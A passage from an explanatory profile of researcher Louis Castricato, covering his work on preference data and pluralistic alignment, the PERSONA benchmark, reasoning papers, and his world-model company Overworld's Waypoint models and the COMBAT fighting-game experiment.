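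His main complaint about preference data is that it reflects the people who write the prompts. He recalls that he and an EleutherAI member, who he thinks was South African, went through Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They found a great deal that would identify a person as American but nothing that would identify one as South African. He blames prompt writers in San Francisco, who he is sure meant well. This is an anecdote from a Discord chat, and he says there is no paper on it. It shows how the problem could persist even with more diverse raters, because raters can only express preferences about the prompts they are given.

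Castricato proposes that developers train models on many sets of rules, so that users can swap rules in and out without retraining them. He asks who could say that one opinion is better than another "if they're both safe opinions".

Someone still has to decide which opinions are safe, and people who disagree about values often disagree about that too. Some people consider frank advice about drug use to be harm reduction, for example, while others consider it harmful. If SynthLabs decides, users can choose only among the values it has approved, and one company is again deciding what alignment means. Castricato's closest answer to this is that SynthLabs works closely with EleutherAI and can draw on its members' many views of alignment, unlike a "mega lab" that announces its own. That would involve more people in the decision, but only people with the time and skill to work on language models.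 Lambert makes this point about open datasets in general, and Castricato agrees. He adds that there is hardly any open research on what principles would suit Korean users, because the researchers with the resources to do it work at companies such as Naver and Samsung.

His view is easier to defend if it is limited to matters such as tone or party politics, where people can disagree without either side being dangerous. A model could adapt to them there even if nobody has settled the difficult cases. But the Pink Elephants method doesn't necessarily let users choose the rule, because it goes into the system prompt, which the business running the chatbot usually writes. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make censorship easier, but argue that the benefit of letting more people set their own limits outweighs that risk.

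### PERSONA

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated people to test how well a model adapts to different users. Developers can collect preferences from a varied group of real people once, but they can't easily call the same people back to judge every new model. Castricato is first author, apparently jointly with Lile, and the other three authors were at Stanford. The paper appeared at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025, according to the reference list of *Prompts to Proxies* (2025).

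The team started with anonymous individual records from the US Census Bureau, added personality traits, values and habits, and had GPT-4 remove inconsistent profiles and fill in the rest, which gave 1,586 personas. The paper's conclusion gives 1,000 for training and 568 for testing, 18 fewer in total, but the size of the dataset fits the higher figure. They took their questions from PRISM, an earlier survey of people around the world, using 3,868 of its controversial prompts.

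They made the preference pairs with DPF. GPT-4 answered a question without seeing a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one, and the team assumed that the persona would prefer the rewrite. They made 200 pairs per persona, or 317,200 in total. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This isn't strong evidence for the team's assumption, because GPT-4 had also written both answers and helped write the personas.

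The team also ran a check with people. They recruited 80 participants, gave each of them one of 20 personas to imitate, and compared their choices on ten questions with those of several language models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would give 50% agreement, then 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.7. Castricato and colleagues report kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for GPT-4 and call them high, but elsewhere they describe its accuracy as relatively low and rank Llama 3 and Mistral Large above it. The bigger problem is that the participants were playing roles. If a student in Ohio and GPT-4 both imitate a retired farmer and make the same choices, they have read the description in the same way and may share the same stereotype. The team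 would have had to ask actual retired farmers to learn their preferences.

As a benchmark, PERSONA tests whether a model can write an answer that suits a given persona. Models that knew nothing about the persona succeeded about 5% of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question. It is unclear whether ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped, because the paper's text reports that it hurt performance and a figure caption reports that it helped. The personas cover only the United States, so PERSONA can't test Castricato's earlier complaint about San Francisco's prompt writers and the rest of the world.

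### From preferences to reasoning

SynthLabs' next papers moved towards reasoning, and Castricato's part in them is less clear. He is sixth of nine authors on *Generative Reward Models*, from October 2024, and isn't among the four listed as equal contributors. *Generative Reward Models* replaces the reward model's single score with a written judgment by a language model, which reads two answers, reasons about them and picks one. Mahan and colleagues sampled many such judgments and used DPO to favour reasoning that led to the choice recorded in the dataset.

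They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions and answers. On new examples from the same set, the model was right 73.9% of the time, about the same as ordinary reward models. On RewardBench, a separate test, it scored 81.9%, against 78.9% for the best trained model that didn't reason and 77.8% for the same Llama model without the training. Each of its scores came from a vote over 32 attempts, so the gain required extra computing. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about human preferences. They suggested that written reasoning could help a model represent people with conflicting views, but they didn't test this.

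Castricato co-wrote *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) with 13 others. The paper lists its authors in random order, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. It argues that textbook solutions leave out most of the thinking that produced them, including the failed attempts, so a model that learns from them can imitate a finished argument without learning how to find one. The paper calls the full search for a solution Meta Chain-of-Thought. It proposes training models on records of that search, including the dead ends, and then using reinforcement learning.

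That training needs many problems with answers that a program can check. The January 2025 paper announced a collection of more than a million. A month later, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) released 251,122 in *Big-Math*, on which Castricato was sixth of 11 authors. They started with about 643,000 existing problems and removed duplicates, proofs and questions with several parts. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option and be rewarded for bad reasoning, but rewrote 47,010 of these as open-ended questions and put them back. For most sources, they kept a problem only if a Llama model reached the listed answer at least once. This filters out many problems whose listed answer is wrong, but also some of the hardest problems. The dataset was still about 20 times the size of MATH, one of the two datasets researchers used most.

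*Big-Math* is the last known paper that lists Castricato at SynthLabs. He was running Overworld by the end of 2025, and Pulse 2.0's *Overworld* article calls him its co-founder and chief executive. He probably stopped working full-time at SynthLabs between February and the end of 2025, but the date is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether he still has a role or stake in the company and what SynthLabs is doing in 2026.

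## Leaving language models for Overworld, 2025 to 2026

Castricato quit his doctorate at Brown and started Overworld, first called Wayfarer Labs, in 2025. The company was about a year old in April 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*, so he probably founded it within a few months of his last known SynthLabs paper. Castricato thinks the field has "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research" and that only applications are left, O'Brien (2026) reports in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, a longer version of the Associated Press story.

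This is hard to reconcile with a paper he co-wrote in January 2025, which proposed a new way to train language models to reason. Shortly before he moved on, he seems to have thought some fundamental work was left. He may have meant only that there were no new ways left to build the models.

He also gave a more positive reason. In early 2026 he wrote, as lcastricato in the Hacker News thread *Waypoint 1.1, a local-first world model for interactive simulation*, that the founders cared more about worlds people could inhabit than about impressive videos.

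### The team and the money

Castricato is co-founder and chief executive of Overworld. In the announcement of its first model, Overworld (2026) names one other co-founder, Shahbuland Matiana, its chief science officer. Matiana built and trained CARP, the story critic from 2021, and worked on the later attempt to use it as a reward. He was at Stability AI when OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in 2024. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *60FPS Playable AI-worlds on Consumer GPUs* (2026), he says Sora's videos looked like worlds nobody could step into, and that he switched from language models to diffusion, the technique behind most image and video generators.

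Spencer Frazier, who was second author of Castricato's 2021 papers on story entropy and on EDGAR, also works at Overworld. The company therefore has at least three people who worked on automated storytelling in 2021.

Kindred Ventures led Overworld's first round of $4.5 million, with Amplify.LA, Garage Capital and several others, including senior people from the data company Snowflake and the game platform Roblox. By April 2026 Overworld had raised about $5 million in total and was trying to raise more. Steve Jang, Kindred's managing partner, told O'Brien that he expects many kinds of model to coexist, without "one large, dense model to rule them all".

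### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has several meanings. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) defines it as a system that maintains a working representation of an environment to predict how it will change. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the startup World Labs, divides world models into renderers that produce convincing images, simulators that reproduce a world's physical structure, and planners that predict what a robot should do.

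Overworld's models are closest to renderers with controls added. A neural network generates each frame from the previous frames and the player's inputs, without a game engine or a map of the scene. *Waypoint-1.5-1B*, the information page for Overworld's second main model, warns that the model is not a simulator with guaranteed physical accuracy.

### How Waypoint-1 generates a frame

Overworld released Waypoint-1 in January 2026. The best public explanation of it is Machine Learning Street Talk's interview with Matiana and Andrew Lapp, who works on training and running the models.

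A separate network first compresses each 360p video frame into a grid of 32 by 32 points, which the main model handles as 256 tokens (16 by 16). Waypoint-1 produces all 256 tokens together, whereas a language model predicts one at a time. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in four steps, using the earlier frames, the text prompt, and the keyboard and mouse inputs at each step.

The method is a form of diffusion called rectified flow. Using the notation of Rajpal, Matiana and colleagues, in *Waypoint-1.5*, the technical report on the next model, let x be the clean compressed frame, ε the random noise and σ the noise level, which runs from 1 down to 0. Then

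noisy frame = x + σv, where v = ε − x

The network learns to estimate v from the noisy frame. Suppose one number in the clean frame is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, so v is 0.8. At a noise level of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.6, and subtracting 0.5 × 0.8 gives back 0.2. But when the model starts from pure noise, many frames are plausible, and its best estimate is close to their average, which looks blurred. It therefore moves only part of the way toward that estimate, then estimates v again and repeats.

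At 60 frames a second, the model must produce 60 × 256 = 15,360 tokens a second. Matiana says each frame takes five passes through the network, four to remove noise and one required by the system's setup. That makes 76,800 token calculations a second.

Lapp says the model runs at 60 frames a second on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. But in a later comparison, Overworld lists Waypoint-1 at 20 frames a second on that card with four steps. Matiana thinks two steps often look good enough, so Lapp's figure may come partly from using fewer steps.

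The model could use only about two seconds of earlier video. In avaer's *Waypoint-1* thread on Hacker News, one user started with a fantasy game scene and walked forward. The character's weapon merged into the scenery, and the world became an abstract science-fiction space. Turning the camera changed the whole style. Lapp attributes the short memory to the computing resources needed to train on long sequences. Thirty seconds of video at 60 frames a second is 1,800 frames, or 460,800 tokens, which Overworld has to divide among several GPUs.

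Another user in avaer's thread thought that 10,000 hours of training data was low for a world model. Castricato replied that "60fps training data goes a long way". At that rate, 10,000 hours is about 2.2 billion frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The high frame rate probably helps the model learn exactly when a key press takes effect, but does much less to expose it to new places.

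Overworld released the weights of Waypoint-1-Small, which has about 2.3 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It trained the model further to produce an update, Waypoint-1.1-Small, which has the same licence. A larger Medium version was in preparation in early 2026, according to CGWORLD (2026).

### Waypoint-1.5

The next main model came out on 9 April 2026, with support for Mac as well as Windows. It has about half as many parameters and runs faster.

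| | Waypoint-1-Small | Waypoint-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.3 billion | 1.28 billion |
| Picture | 360p | "720p", with a separate 360p version |
| Gameplay used in training | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Memory | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Controls taken into account | every frame | 15 times a second |
| Frames a second on an RTX 5090, four steps | 20 | 56 |

Overworld advertised about 100 times more training data, but the published totals differ by a factor of ten. The "720p" version generates images of 512 by 1,024 pixels, about 57% of the pixels in a standard 720p image. Its memory covers 512 frames, or 8.5 seconds at 60 frames a second. Most of the network's layers use only about the last second, and every fourth layer also uses a sparse sample of the earlier frames.

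For Castricato's argument that interaction comes first, the most important change in Waypoint-1.5 is that it takes new input less often, every 67 milliseconds instead of every 17 for Waypoint-1 at full speed. Waypoint-1.5 compresses four video frames into one, so it generates 15 compressed frames a second instead of 60. Even at 512 tokens per compressed frame, it generates 7,680 tokens a second, half as many as Waypoint-1, for a larger picture. In January, Matiana had criticised other video models for this kind of compression because it delays the response to the player. His example was a slower model with a gap of 167 milliseconds, so Waypoint-1.5 is a compromise between Waypoint-1 and that model.

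The training does favour the controls in other ways. Before release, the model needed 120 passes through the network for each compressed frame. The team trained a faster copy to get similar results in four, using a slow "teacher" version of the model. They exaggerated the teacher's output in the direction of the player's inputs with a weight of 15, compared with 2 for the earlier frames. They also trained the fast copy on frames it had generated itself, so that it would learn to handle its own errors.

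Waypoint-1.5 no longer takes text directly. On the hosted service, other software turns a prompt into a starting image and a short video clip, which the model then continues. The weights of both versions are open under the Apache licence, and the software that runs them is under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. The gameplay dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can run and modify the model but can't reproduce its training.

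Rajpal and colleagues tested only speed. They didn't ask players whether the world responded properly or measure how often a key press had the intended effect. Those tests would be more relevant to what Overworld is trying to do than the frame rate is.

### An opponent that learns from watching

Movement through a scene is easier to model than the behavior of an opponent who fights back. *COMBAT* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attempted the harder task with the fighting game Tekken 3. Castricato, Matiana, Lapp and Frazier were among its eight authors. The team recorded 1,000 rounds, or about seven hours of play, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model to generate the next frame from the earlier frames and Player 1's button presses. They also recorded Player 2's button presses but withheld them from the model, so it had to learn how an opponent tends to behave in order to predict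 the next frame.

People then counted the opponent's punches and kicks in generated fights and in the original ones. In the table, 1.00 would match the original.

| Training step | Number of strikes | Ratio of punches to kicks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.87 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 3.90 |
| 1,500 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 1.79 | 1.47 |

No version matched the human players on both measures. The last opponent struck 79% more often than they did, and the paper reports that performance declined with further training. The paper calls this "human-like", which overstates the similarity.

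The counts also don't measure whether the opponent reacts to anything, so a character punching and kicking at random could score 1.00 on both. A better test would be to start from the same frame, change only Player 1's moves and check whether Player 2 responds differently. The paper describes counterattacks and combinations in the generated fights, so the opponent probably does react to some extent. The faster version reached 85 frames a second on a data-centre GPU, but its opponent was less responsive and attacked less.

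### "No other world model"

In June 2026 Castricato told O'Brien that there was "no other world model where you can just walk through doors" or interact with such a detailed environment. Matiana had explained to GamesBeat that in an ordinary game, a door opens only if a developer has programmed it to open and built something behind it, but a world model can generate the room as the player walks in.

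Taken literally, the claim is wrong. GameNGen, a 2024 Google system, generates DOOM frame by frame in response to the player, and DOOM has many doors. Oasis, described in *No Game Engine Required*, did the same for a Minecraft-like world, using keystrokes and mouse movements. COMBAT's abstract, published three months before the interview, begins by acknowledging that existing world models can simulate interactions with static objects.

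Castricato may have meant that no other model does this across many kinds of detailed scene, which is a more plausible claim. Some competitors are weaker here than they look. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) runs in real time on a single data-centre GPU and keeps a place intact when the user looks away, which Waypoint does poorly, but World Labs described exploring scenes in its announcement and didn't mention changing them. Google's Genie is a closer rival. In his Hacker News post, Castricato credited Genie and similar systems with showing what was possible at massive scale, and said Overworld's contribution was to make it local and accessible.

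His claim has become harder to defend since June. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (September 2026) presents a system that generates 720p video and sound in real time. Users type actions for any character or for the scene, such as a sword slash or a room flooding with water. Waypoint-1.5 has no sound and accepts only keyboard and mouse input once a scene is running, although those controls suit a fast game better than typing does. All of these companies choose their own demonstrations, and nobody has published a test that compares them on interaction.

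Overworld has a stronger case on hardware. Waypoint-1.5 has open weights and runs on gaming graphics cards that people already own. Runway, by contrast, offers its system as a research preview, and Genie runs on Google's servers.

Memory is a bigger problem for the doors. After a player spends ten seconds in a room, the model no longer has a record of the street outside, so the street may be different when the player leaves. Matiana says Castricato likes to imagine a viewer stepping into a film, having a beer with the protagonist and leaving, and the protagonist remembering the conversation. Waypoint-1.5 can't do this because it can't hold a conversation and has less than ten seconds of memory.

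### His current role and alignment

Castricato was still chief executive in the latest reports that give his title. In May 2026 Reactor, which sells a platform for running real-time models, announced that Overworld was using the platform and quoted him as chief executive. Waypoint-1.5 appears to be Overworld's latest main model as of December 2026.

Castricato has no known alignment papers or public statements on alignment from 2026. The closest is the safety section of the Waypoint-1.5 report, on which he is the last author. It covers filtering sexual content and personal information out of the training data, checking what the hosted service generates, and testing the system before release. These are content moderation measures and don't address whose preferences a model should follow, the question he worked on at SynthLabs.

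Overworld's safety measures recall Castricato's earlier views. Its hosted service rewrites unsafe prompts instead of refusing them, and returns only the rewritten prompt, without listing what it removed. In 2024 Castricato had called Google's rewriting of prompts a hack and preferred to balance the training data. Overworld also filters its training data, which matters more for people who download the weights, because they don't necessarily get the hosted service's protections.
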